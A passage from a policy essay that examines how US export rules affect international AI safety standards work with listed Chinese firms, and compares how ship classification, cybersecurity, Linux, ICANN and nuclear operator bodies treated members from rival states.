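BIS defines a standard here as any document that provides, for common and repeated use, rules, guidelines or technical characteristics for products or related processes and production methods. Standards-related activities include writing, revising, interpreting and applying a standard, as well as conformity assessment. BIS removed wording that had limited the exclusion to voluntary standards, so a safety standard can still qualify if a government later makes it compulsory.

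A standard can count as "published" even if a consortium gives it only to members, as long as any interested person can join by paying the fee and the consortium doesn't restrict further sharing. A standard would not meet this definition if the consortium chose its members or required them to keep the final text secret.

Earlier rules authorised releases to particular listed companies. The 2024 rule instead places any release that meets both conditions outside the EAR, whoever receives it, so an American participant no longer needs to check every other participant against several lists. Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024) warns that the exclusion doesn't cover technology under tighter controls, or technical data controlled under the separate US arms export regulations.

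The exclusion is still in force. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, but it took effect on publication on 18 July 2024. An August 2026 copy of the contents of BIS's *15 CFR Part 734*, the relevant part of the regulations, still lists it, and the Linux Foundation's 2026 guide treats it as current law. BIS amended Part 734 again in November 2026, but neither its summary of that rule nor the law firm Morrison Foerster's mentions any change to standards work.

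### A Zhipu engineer in a safety working group

Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, has signed international AI safety commitments. On 16 January 2025 the United States added ten Zhipu entities to the Entity List because, according to the Federal Register, their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Anyone sending them an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations now needs a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis and that it already had the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). MLex expected the listing to affect the company's work with foreign partners (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025).

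Suppose a Zhipu engineer joins an AI safety working group with engineers from several American labs. The group starts by drafting a taxonomy of incidents, a list of categories for companies to use when they report AI accidents. The taxonomy should count as a standard because it gives guidelines for common and repeated use. The Control List has no obvious entry for categories of accident, so the taxonomy is EAR99 if it is subject to the EAR at all. Because the group also intends to publish the taxonomy online, the Americans can share drafts with the Zhipu engineer and discuss them without a licence.

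It shouldn't matter that some of what participants say will never appear in the final taxonomy, because the publication condition applies to the resulting standard and not to every suggestion made while writing it. The Linux Foundation suggests that clear records such as meeting minutes could demonstrate the intent to publish. An American who illustrates one of the categories with details of her lab's security system should check those details separately, because they may be under stricter control or have little to do with writing the standard.

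The group then wants to share a set of questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It keeps the questions secret because developers could train their models on a public set and some questions might help an attacker. The exclusion doesn't apply if members share the set only to compare their models, because they then have no published standard and no plan to publish one. Unless the questions are outside the EAR for some other reason, the American labs need a licence before they give them to Zhipu, and BIS would probably refuse.

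The group could publish a standard on how to run such tests while keeping the questions secret. It could then argue that sharing the questions is part of conformity assessment for a published standard. BIS's treatment of "plugfests", confidential sessions where competitors connect unreleased products to find out why they don't work together, gives this argument some support. The Linux Foundation reads BIS's 2024 response as accepting plugfests as standards-related activity. But companies at a plugfest normally exchange only what they need to fix a fault, which is much less than a whole test set. Questions about pathogens or computer intrusion might also contain information that the Control List controls more strictly, and would then fail the item condition. A lab would be wise to ask BIS before relying on this argument.

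Leaving the questions with an independent tester would be safer. The tester could run them on each company's model and give Zhipu only its own results. Even then, a detailed explanation of why its model failed might reveal some of the questions.

Finally, suppose an American chip engineer offers to explain how an advanced AI processor works so that the group can write a standard for monitoring large training runs. Technology for such chips fails the item condition because the Control List controls it for reasons beyond anti-terrorism. Promising to publish the standard doesn't change that. The engineer could still discuss information that is already public, or help write the standard without revealing any controlled design.

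### What a listed company receives and what it contributes

The Entity List mainly restricts what goes to a listed company. The licence requirement applies when the company is, for example, the buyer, recipient or end user of an item subject to the EAR. If the Zhipu engineer describes an accident involving her company's model, or proposes a new category for the taxonomy, she is sending information to the Americans, and the listing doesn't normally prevent them from hearing it.

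Their reply may be an export, however. If an American engineer explains how his lab fixed the same fault, he is giving technical information to Zhipu. The exclusion covers his explanation if it meets the item condition and he gives it for a standard that meets the publication condition. The exclusion is unlikely to cover private advice over dinner about repairing Zhipu's model. A chair who circulates a draft combining everyone's suggestions is also sending Zhipu whatever the American labs contributed.

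Under a confidential incident-reporting scheme, Zhipu could therefore send its reports to the American labs but might receive only published summaries in return. It would then have little reason to keep reporting.

### Listed companies in AI consortia

Listed Chinese companies now belong to several AI groups based in the United States. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on 24 February 2026 that Huawei had joined as a Gold member. The foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, then had 146 members in total. It maintains shared software and protocols for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. One of the protocols, MCP, connects agents to other software. The foundation tells new members that they can directly shape its emerging standards. An employee of Amazon's cloud business chairs its governing board.

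Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that the Commerce Department added to its Entity List in December 2022, joined the PyTorch Foundation in September 2026. PyTorch is open-source software for building and training AI models. As a Platinum member, Cambricon has one seat on the governing board and one on the technical advisory council (Linux Foundation, *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*, 2026). Alibaba Cloud joined on the same terms. Huawei has been a member since 2023 and helped start a working group on making PyTorch run on different kinds of chips.

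These memberships show that a listing doesn't have to keep a company out of an American consortium, or even off its board. They are weaker evidence that a consortium can carry safety norms. PyTorch's developers post their code publicly, so much of the technical exchange would be outside the EAR even without the standards exclusion. Huawei and Cambricon also have a commercial reason to take part, because they want the most widely used AI software to run on their chips, while a developer gets no comparable reward for sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test.

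### The Affiliates Rule and remote access to chips

In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the US and Chinese governments.

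If the suspension ends, a new wholly owned Zhipu subsidiary would face the same licence requirement as its parent, even if the Entity List didn't name it. This would not affect the incident taxonomy, because information that passes the 2024 test is outside the EAR whoever receives it. But American labs would have to find out who owns each member before sharing the secret test questions. Such checks would be harder for small standards organisations than for large companies. Commenters had already complained to BIS about the cost of repeatedly screening participants.

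Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips by renting time in data centres abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the precision of the calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

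Discussing a standard doesn't require a data centre, so the rule doesn't change what people may say in a meeting. It could affect a joint project that lent Zhipu a large computing cluster to test its models, though many tests would need far fewer chips than the threshold.

BIS also removed a Control List entry for the weights of certain AI models in the November rule. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some unpublished weights may therefore now meet the item condition. A lab would still have to show that it was releasing them for a standards-related activity, and it's hard to think of standards work that would require a competitor's complete model.

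### Whether the limits should be tighter

The security case for tighter limits starts with Zhipu, which the US listed on the grounds that its research strengthens China's military. If it does, American labs arguably shouldn't help its engineers improve. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that advanced models could help states develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. A detailed discussion of how to test for these abilities could also teach someone how to build them into a model.

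The item condition may be too loose for this kind of knowledge. EAR99 means only that an item has no entry on the Control List, and the list describes advanced chips in far more detail than methods for training or testing AI models. Valuable know-how could therefore count as "low-level" technology. Participants also learn things in meetings that a published standard leaves out, such as which approaches a lab tried and abandoned. They can easily record an intent to publish in the minutes, and it would be hard to prove later that they never had one.

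BIS argued in 2022 that requiring publication "undermines any risk of unwanted transfer of proprietary technology". This goes too far, since abandoned approaches may never be published. But American labs compete with one another, so a lab is unlikely to explain its best training methods in a meeting, whether or not a Chinese company is present.

BIS argued against tighter limits in 2024, judging that losing American influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level information. Other countries would keep setting standards without the Americans, and American companies would have to build products to foreign standards. CSIS noted that Huawei held more patents essential to 5G than any other company, so a worldwide 5G standard without Huawei was hard to imagine. This argument is mainly about commercial leadership, and it would carry less weight for an AI safety standard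 that generated no royalties.

Some comments to BIS were about safety. One organisation warned that a company shut out of standards work might stop telling others about security flaws it had found. BIS itself cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, where American and Russian regulators work together on aviation safety. If the United States stopped taking part, BIS argued, others would write the rules that aircraft everywhere follow. An AI developer with no say in a safety standard may also be less willing to adopt it, and the standard can't reduce the risk from that developer's models unless the developer adopts it.

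The present rule seems right for public documents such as an incident taxonomy, because the information will be public anyway and a listed developer's experience could improve it. The security case for restriction is stronger for secret evaluations of dangerous abilities, and the existing licence requirement already lets BIS refuse permission for these. BIS could still explain how its legal test applies to secret AI evaluations, including those run by an independent tester. Without such guidance, a lab's lawyers may forbid more than the law does, as IEEE did in 2019.

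## Bodies that suspended or expelled members from a rival state

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, technical bodies with Russian members had to decide whether to keep them. The association of the world's main ship inspectors expelled its Russian member within three weeks. FIRST, the computer security forum that had suspended Huawei in 2019, suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams. In 2024, developers of the Linux operating system removed about a dozen maintainers associated with Russia. ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, refused to cut off Russia's domains.

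These decisions had different effects on safety, largely because an expelled member can keep following a published rule but can't exchange confidential warnings on its own.

### What ship classification involves

A classification society writes rules for a ship's hull, engines and equipment. Its surveyors check the ship against these rules during construction and throughout its working life. Owners need the resulting certificate, called class, to buy insurance and enter ports. Many governments also let the societies issue the safety certificates that international treaties require.

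The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets common safety requirements for its members, such as how to protect engines against explosions. According to IACS, its members' rules cover more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. These standards protect people such as crews and residents of coastal towns. Insurers and ports enforce them by making it hard for an owner to trade without a respected certificate.

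### The vote to expel the Russian Register

The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping had belonged to IACS for more than 50 years. On 9 March 2022 the European Union added it to a list of state-owned enterprises subject to financing limits, according to Lloyd's List's *Russian class expelled from IACS*. According to the Register's own account, *International Association of Classification Societes has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), the IACS chair proposed withdrawing its membership the next day, and three-quarters of the members agreed in a secret ballot on 11 March, over the objections of some others. The IACS charter requires at least 75 per cent, or nine of the 12 members, so if the Register's figure is exact, the motion passed with the minimum number of votes.

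IACS explained the decision in a short statement, which appears in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022). It cited outside legal advice and sanctions, particularly those of the United Kingdom, where it is based, and called the Russian membership "no longer tenable". But according to Lloyd's List, the sanctions did not forbid that membership, and council members had also considered the political and reputational damage of keeping it. Legal risk probably influenced the decision, but the members seem to have had a choice.

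The Russian Register called the vote a breach of the charter and said it would appeal. It also said the IACS council still considered it competent. IACS's statement contains no complaint about the register's inspections, so the register could not have regained its place by inspecting ships better.

### Who inspected Russian ships afterwards

Lloyd's Register, the British society, had started withdrawing class from Russian-controlled ships the day before the vote. The leading Norwegian, French and American societies also stopped serving Russian companies. Some observers expected the expulsion to do serious damage. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, from the US military academy at West Point, judged that Russian ships could no longer feasibly take over domestic routes that foreign container lines had abandoned.

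However, another IACS member soon certified Russian oil tankers. By June 2022 the Indian Register of Shipping had certified more than 80 ships managed by a Dubai subsidiary of Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russian oil tankers get India safety cover via Dubai company* (2022). The Indian Register said it had not classed ships that Russian companies owned, flagged or managed. IACS said it didn't discuss its members' commercial activities. At one point about a third of the tankers the Indian Register classed belonged to the "dark fleet" that carries sanctioned oil, according to Lloyd's List's *Russia's dark fleet tankers shift class to India Shipping Register*.

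American sanctions on individual ships did more to end this arrangement than the expulsion did. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned 14 tankers with Indian certificates. The Indian Register withdrew its certification from 12 of them, and all 12 moved to the Russian Register starting in April, as Verma, Saul and Stolyarov (2024) reported for Reuters.

The Russian Register has since taken on more of the fleet. It now classes 26 of the 38 sanctioned tankers that fly the flag of Equatorial Guinea, according to *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers*, an analysis by Windward, which sells ship-tracking data. Windward could not establish who, if anyone, classes the other 12. More tankers also sail under Russia's own flag. Russian-flagged tankers carried 11.2 per cent of the country's seaborne oil exports in the first quarter of 2026, up from 3.2 per cent a year earlier, according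 to *The Role of the Russian Flag in Shadow Fleet Operations* (Petrenko, Kravtsev and colleagues, 2026). A new decree from President Putin makes registration easier for large ships less than 25 years old, according to MarineLink's *Russia Eases Ship Registration Rules to Bolster Tanker Fleet Expansion* (4 December 2026).

### Evidence on safety and insurance

Port authorities inspect visiting foreign ships and can detain dangerous ones. They also record when they hold the ship's classification society responsible. Tokyo MoU's *Performance of Recognized Organization* gives the following figures for the Asia-Pacific region in 2023–2025. The last column is the second divided by the first.

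| Society | Inspections | Detentions blamed on the society | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 13,009 | 10 | 0.08% |
| DNV (Norway) | 22,513 | 29 | 0.13% |
| Russian Maritime Register | 689 | 3 | 0.44% |
| Indian Register | 594 | 5 | 0.84% |
| Union Bureau of Shipping | 651 | 27 | 4.1% |

The Russian Register's rate is higher than those of the leading Western societies but far below the worst, and the port authorities put it in their "high" performance group. European and other North Atlantic ports also rate it "high". Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) lists 146 inspections of its ships and no detentions.

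That is a small sample. If one ship in a hundred deserved detention, inspectors would still have a 23 per cent chance of finding none in 146 inspections. European inspectors now see far fewer of these ships than in the previous table, from Paris MoU (2025), which recorded 476 inspections and one detention. They are also unlikely to see the most worrying ones, because tankers under EU sanctions can't normally call at EU ports. Many of these tankers are old enough that mainstream owners would have scrapped them, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, a commentary from a British defence institute. The inspection records show no sign of a collapse in Russian standards, but they are weak evidence about the oldest sanctioned tankers.

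Insurance has clearly changed. In 2024 only 29.4 per cent of tankers carrying Russian crude had liability cover from the International Group, the mainstream insurers' association, compared with more than 90 per cent of those carrying only non-Russian cargo (Kyiv School of Economics [KSE], 2025). By early 2026 Petrenko and colleagues, from the same school, could identify insurance for 31 of 82 Russian-flagged tankers, and Russian companies insured 30 of those 31. Some of the other 51 may have cover that the researchers couldn't trace. The expulsion is only one possible cause, and KSE links the shift mainly to Russia's wish to avoid a Western price cap on its oil, which Western insurers had to help enforce.

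Weak insurance matters most after an accident. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean while carrying 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas. The ship drifted for more than a month, and Russia sent no salvage operation, leaving Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with it, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing from the energy research centre CREA. The explosion alone doesn't show that a surveyor missed a fault.

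### The Russian Register still uses IACS rules

The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping lost its IACS membership but kept the association's rules. Its list of current rules includes a supplement of IACS requirements, interpretations and recommendations. In 2025 it sent clients a long digest, *Requirements of IMO, IACS and other international organizations which enter into force*, with links to IACS's website. It issued another update in July 2026. Its experts also still attend meetings of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, in London. In March 2026 they took part in a session on ship equipment as members of the Russian delegation.

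The register has good reason to do this, because its clients' ships still visit foreign ports and many IACS documents explain how to apply treaties that bind those ships anyway. But a digest doesn't prove that surveyors enforce each requirement, and IACS members have lost a direct way to question those who don't.

### FIRST suspends Huawei and Russian teams

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, began in 1990 in response to a computer worm. Its members, which include governments and companies such as Cisco, Google and Alibaba, share intelligence on security threats, according to TechNode (2019). A team that learns of an attack can warn others before the details become public.

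FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019 on legal advice, after the United States changed its export rules in August (FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*). In a statement quoted by Fierce Network, FIRST said it regretted that it "had to suspend" the company and planned to work with both Huawei and the US export bureau on a solution. Its director argued that everyone should try to limit the effect of such rules on incident responders. The law seems to have driven this decision much more than it drove the IACS vote. Alibaba's membership suggests that FIRST was not breaking with China as a whole.

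Even so, the suspension went further than the export rules, which mainly limit what a listed company receives, because it also stopped Huawei from using the forum to warn others. TechNode noted that the suspension could put many of Huawei's users at risk. Those users included telephone companies and their customers outside China. Nobody appears to have measured how many warnings the suspension blocked or whether any attack succeeded as a result.

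In March 2022 FIRST sent the Russian security company Kaspersky a letter temporarily suspending its industrial security team. Kaspersky (2022) replied that the decision undermined trust among experts from different countries, and that the company still shared FIRST's principles "in their entirety". Kaspersky's statement mentions no legal ground for the suspension and no date or condition for the team's return, so it is hard to tell whether FIRST was again following legal advice or acting in solidarity with Ukraine. It is also unclear whether Huawei or any of the teams suspended in 2022 have returned.

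Unlike the Russian Register, Kaspersky could not continue as before on its own. It can publish its research and contact other companies directly, but agreeing with FIRST's principles doesn't give it access to members' private warnings.

### Linux removes Russian maintainers

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, while maintainers review proposed changes to particular parts. On 18 October 2024 the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2024) deleted about a dozen names from the list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". He wrote that those removed could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, affirmed the decision five days later, according to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024).

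Other developers objected to how little Kroah-Hartman had explained. Uytterhoeven (2024) asked which requirements he meant and what documents would be enough, and feared that the vague wording invited abuse. WangYuli (2024), writing from an address at the Chinese software company UnionTech, asked him to notify the people he had removed. Shubin (2024), who had entries in the list himself, complained that the developers hadn't even moved the removed names to the file that credits past contributors.

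The removal apparently applied only to maintainers who worked for sanctioned companies. Unlike the Entity List, US Treasury sanctions can prohibit almost any dealings with such a company. This may explain why Huawei can belong to Linux Foundation groups while the Russian maintainers lost their posts, even though both work on public code. The kernel's leaders probably had little choice about the removal under sanctions law, but they could have given notice and explained the conditions for return.

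Russian companies can still run Linux and adapt it. The removals immediately harmed the parts of the kernel that lost an experienced reviewer. *Why remove whole entries?* (DemiMarie, 2024), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, noted that developers soon proposed restoring some entries without the removed maintainers, and that Kroah-Hartman approved.

### ICANN refuses to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN for strict sanctions on Russia through the domain name system, which directs users to websites. Ukraine wanted Russia to lose its internet addresses and country domains such as .ru, partly to limit propaganda. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March.

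Marby replied that, for a country's domain, ICANN mostly checks requests from the authorised people in that country, and that its agreed policies don't let it disconnect the domain unilaterally (Internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022)). He added that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" (Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*). He also objected on principle, writing that, "regardless of the provocations", ICANN's mission did not include punishing parts of the internet (TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet*).

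Ukraine asked ICANN to delete .ru, which would have made Russian websites unreachable for ordinary users, including opponents of the war. IACS, by contrast, took away one organisation's seat and left ships' certificates in force. Lloyd's Register came closer to Ukraine's request when it withdrew class from the ships themselves.

On 10 March, 36 internet policy specialists, including current and former ICANN directors, proposed a narrower measure, a list of sanctioned domains and addresses that network operators could block (Murphy, 2022). This would have let operators target a military or propaganda site without disconnecting a whole country.

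### Leverage, legal risk and solidarity

Western measures as a whole made Russia's oil trade more expensive, and RUSI cites an estimate that the shadow fleet cost $14 billion to build. Supporters of expulsion can argue that it also puts pressure on the hostile state, but the Russian Register's expulsion from IACS probably contributed little, since another IACS member took over many of the tankers within months. Once ships move to Russian inspectors, insurers and flags, Western governments also have fewer ways to influence them. A threat of expulsion works best while the member still depends on the group and can avoid expulsion by changing its own conduct, which the Russian Register could not do because it had no power to end the war.

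Legal risk is a stronger reason, because a body that breaks sanctions or export law can expose its staff and other members to penalties. Members may also reasonably refuse, out of solidarity, to work with an arm of a state that has invaded its neighbour, even if their refusal changes nothing.

Both reasons are stronger grounds for removing a member from votes and leadership posts than for cutting off safety information. A ship with a cracked hull endangers any coast it passes, and attackers can exploit a flaw in a Huawei router wherever the router is used. Where the law allows it, a body that expels a member could therefore keep a separate channel for urgent warnings and state what the member must do to return. Of the bodies that removed members, only the Linux developers are known to have named a condition for return, and they didn't say which documents would satisfy it.

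## Nuclear operators' peer reviews since Chernobyl

Companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It is best known for peer reviews, in which experienced staff from other nuclear companies spend at least ten working days at a plant and tell its managers what to improve. The ship inspectors' association expelled its Russian members after the invasion of Ukraine, but WANO did not. WANO's website lists both the head of Russia's nuclear operator and the head of the American industry's safety institute among its governors.

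These peer reviews are perhaps the clearest case of a demanding safety practice spreading between hostile states. But WANO keeps its reports secret, so outsiders know much more about who takes part than about how much safer the plants have become.

### From Three Mile Island to Moscow

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, portrays safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

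Rees's title refers to the executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would harm the whole industry. American law gave them a financial reason to think so. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made the companies one another's insurers.

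Suppose 100 companies each run one plant, the plants are equally likely to have an accident, and an accident anywhere would hurt every company equally. Then 99 per cent of the risk to any one company comes from plants it doesn't run, so it has a strong reason to find out how the others run theirs. A careless company still has too little reason to reform, because most of the harm from its accidents would fall on the others, so they have to put pressure on it.

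Every year the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO's inspections also influence the premiums that the industry's mutual insurer charges. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damning information to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

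In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The accident spread radioactive material across much of Europe and turned many people against nuclear power, including in countries with quite different reactors. This gave Western operators a reason to care how Soviet operators ran their plants.

Nearly all of the world's 150 nuclear operators, from 31 countries, met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign WANO's charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, the British electricity executive who became its first chairman, said, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us." The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that the founders wanted to share information faster, build a common database and put plant staff in direct contact.

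The founders of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) modelled many of its programmes on those of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. They divided the work among regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London. Soviet-bloc operators could therefore join through Moscow instead of a Western-run centre.

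### How a peer review works

Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described the peer review procedure in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. A team has a leader and up to 25 reviewers. The leader must have reached the level of plant manager, with at least ten years' industry experience. Reviewers need five years' experience and a post such as shift manager. Teams include foreigners and, whenever possible, someone from each regional centre.

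About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its procedures, performance figures and analyses of past incidents. Some members make a preliminary visit. During the review, the team watches people work, interviews them, checks documents and tours the site. It covers operations, maintenance, chemistry, engineering, radiation protection and training, and matters that cut across departments, such as fire protection and emergency planning. It also checks whether the plant has acted on WANO's reports about serious events elsewhere.

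The reviewers compare what they see with a long written description of an ideal plant. Where the plant falls short, they record an "area for improvement" and list the supporting facts, likely causes and possible consequences.

New plants are reviewed before they start up. In September 2026 a Moscow Centre team under Wang Tingkui visited Akkuyu in Turkey, which the Russian state company Rosatom is building. The team gave control-room crews three scenarios on a full-scale simulator and watched how they handled equipment failures, according to the Russian news agency Prime's *Experts begin pre-startup review of Akkuyu's first unit* (2026).

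At the end of a review, the team checks that senior managers accept the facts, then presents the main problems to the company's chief executive in person. Only the company and WANO's regional centres receive the report. WANO also gives each plant a confidential score that compares its safety with that of other plants worldwide, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

WANO can't fine a company or shut down a reactor, but a plant with a bad result has to draw up corrective actions, and its regional centre can send specialists to help. A smaller team returns after about two years to see what has changed, and the next full review follows two years later. WANO has also recently begun monitoring performance data continuously between visits to decide how closely to work with each plant.

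### Evidence that plants changed

WANO gained early access to plants in the former Soviet bloc. According to its official history, an international team carried out WANO's first peer review in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, which uses Soviet-designed reactors. The first two reviews of reactors about to start up took place in Ukraine. By 2014 WANO had conducted more than 500 reviews, covering nearly every operating plant in the world.

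Its teams also visited Iran's Bushehr plant in 2011 and later returned with 25 experts to examine it in 12 fields, the Azerbaijani news agency Trend reported.

Peer reviews take more commitment than signing a declaration, because managers let two dozen foreign specialists into their plants and the companies that lend those specialists lose senior staff for weeks. It is harder to tell what the plants did with the advice. WANO began collecting performance indicators in 1990, so it has almost no earlier figures for comparison.

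US reactors ran at less than 60 per cent of their capacity in the early 1980s and more than 93 per cent in 2019, according to Alexei Soldatov's slides, *The Role of WANO in Improving Nuclear Power* (2024). A plant that breaks down less often is probably better run, but output is an imperfect measure of safety because a company can also raise it by shortening maintenance.

INPO was one of several causes of the American improvement. The federal regulator also reformed itself after Three Mile Island, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make the industry safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but also stresses the government's role as a check on the industry. The effects of INPO and the regulator are hard to separate, since executives took INPO's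 warnings more seriously when they knew that the regulator might hear of them.

In Eastern Europe, several other things changed during the same years:

- Western governments paid for equipment and training at Soviet-designed plants.
- Countries strengthened their national regulators.
- The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted in 1994, committed them to report on their plants to meetings of other governments.
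- The European Union made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agree to close their riskiest reactors as a condition of joining.

Closing a dangerous reactor probably did more for safety than any peer review could. But the convention and the EU's conditions both came after 1992, so they can't explain why Paks admitted foreign operators that year. Reviewers can also notice bad control-room habits that new equipment wouldn't fix. WANO probably helped, but it shouldn't be credited with most of the region's improvement.

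Russia could provide a partial test of how much the EU's conditions mattered, because its plants had peer reviews, Western aid and the convention but no prospect of EU membership. If they improved as much as Hungary's, the EU's conditions would look less important. Researchers would need comparable safety data, but WANO keeps its scores private.

### Secrecy, weak sanctions and Fukushima

Secrecy allows a company to describe its own review however it likes. In July 2026 a team of 13 from WANO's Moscow Centre reviewed Russia's floating nuclear plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*. Rosatom announced that the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022, and the plant's director ranked it among the best in Russia (World Nuclear News, *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*, 2026). Nobody outside WANO and the company can check whether either statement is true. Even *Reflections on the WANO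 Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), a research paper on the method, was marked as restricted to partners in the authors' project.

Kovynev replies that reviewers depend on what ordinary staff tell them, and that staff would say less if their words might become public. This is a good reason to keep interviews and detailed findings secret, but a weaker reason to hide a plant's overall score, which doesn't reveal who said what. If scores were published, though, managers might treat the reviewers as inspectors and try to hide problems from them.

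WANO's lack of formal penalties is a more serious weakness between rival states. An American company that ignores INPO may face higher insurance premiums and a suspicious regulator, but no single insurer or regulator backs WANO in both Russia and the United States. WANO could threaten to expel a negligent operator, but expulsion would deprive the plant of the advice it most needed and leave its neighbours no safer.

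The Fukushima accident exposed a different gap. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Japanese plant and cut the power that cooled its reactors, three of which melted down. WANO's reviews dealt with how people ran a plant and were not meant to assess whether its sea wall was high enough.

WANO responded with a commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries. Peer reviews were voluntary at first, but WANO now requires every member to host one every four years. It also added the confidential score, reviews of company headquarters every six years, and checks on spent fuel storage and preparations for severe accidents. Reviewers also look at whether a company properly manages the design features that keep its reactors safe. However, WANO still doesn't evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it, so a review could praise the staff of a plant built in an unsafe location.

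### After the invasion of Ukraine

Ukrainian plants had belonged to the Moscow Centre since 1989, but Energoatom, the state company that runs Ukraine's working reactors, was already moving away from it before the full-scale war. In October 2019 it agreed with the Moscow and Paris centres that Paris would handle its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

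Russian forces seized the closed Chornobyl plant on 24 February 2022 and Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear plant in Europe, on 4 March. Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, then asked WANO to consider closing its Moscow Centre and creating a new one for operators of the same type of reactor. He also wanted urgent missions to the two occupied plants without Moscow's involvement, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia's nuclear terrorism*.

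WANO kept the Moscow Centre but let the Ukrainian operators leave. On 31 March its board transferred Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris Centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). Chornobyl, which has a separate operator, followed in July. The plant's managers said in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) that the occupation had made staying impossible and that the Moscow Centre had never condemned Russia's actions.

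The regional structure made this compromise possible. Ukrainian engineers no longer had to work through an office in Moscow, and Russian plants stayed in the association. Many Ukrainians reasonably wanted a stronger response to a country whose troops had fired on a nuclear plant. But expelling the Russian operator would have ended WANO's access to dozens of reactors without giving it any obvious influence over the army.

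In October 2022 WANO's board resolved that no member plant should become "isolated from the industry". Its chief executive said WANO would normally have scheduled a review of Zaporizhzhia immediately, but could not send a team until it was sure its people would be safe (World Nuclear News, *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). At its next general meeting, in Abu Dhabi, WANO promised support to Zaporizhzhia and to Russia's Kursk plant because both were close to the fighting (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*).

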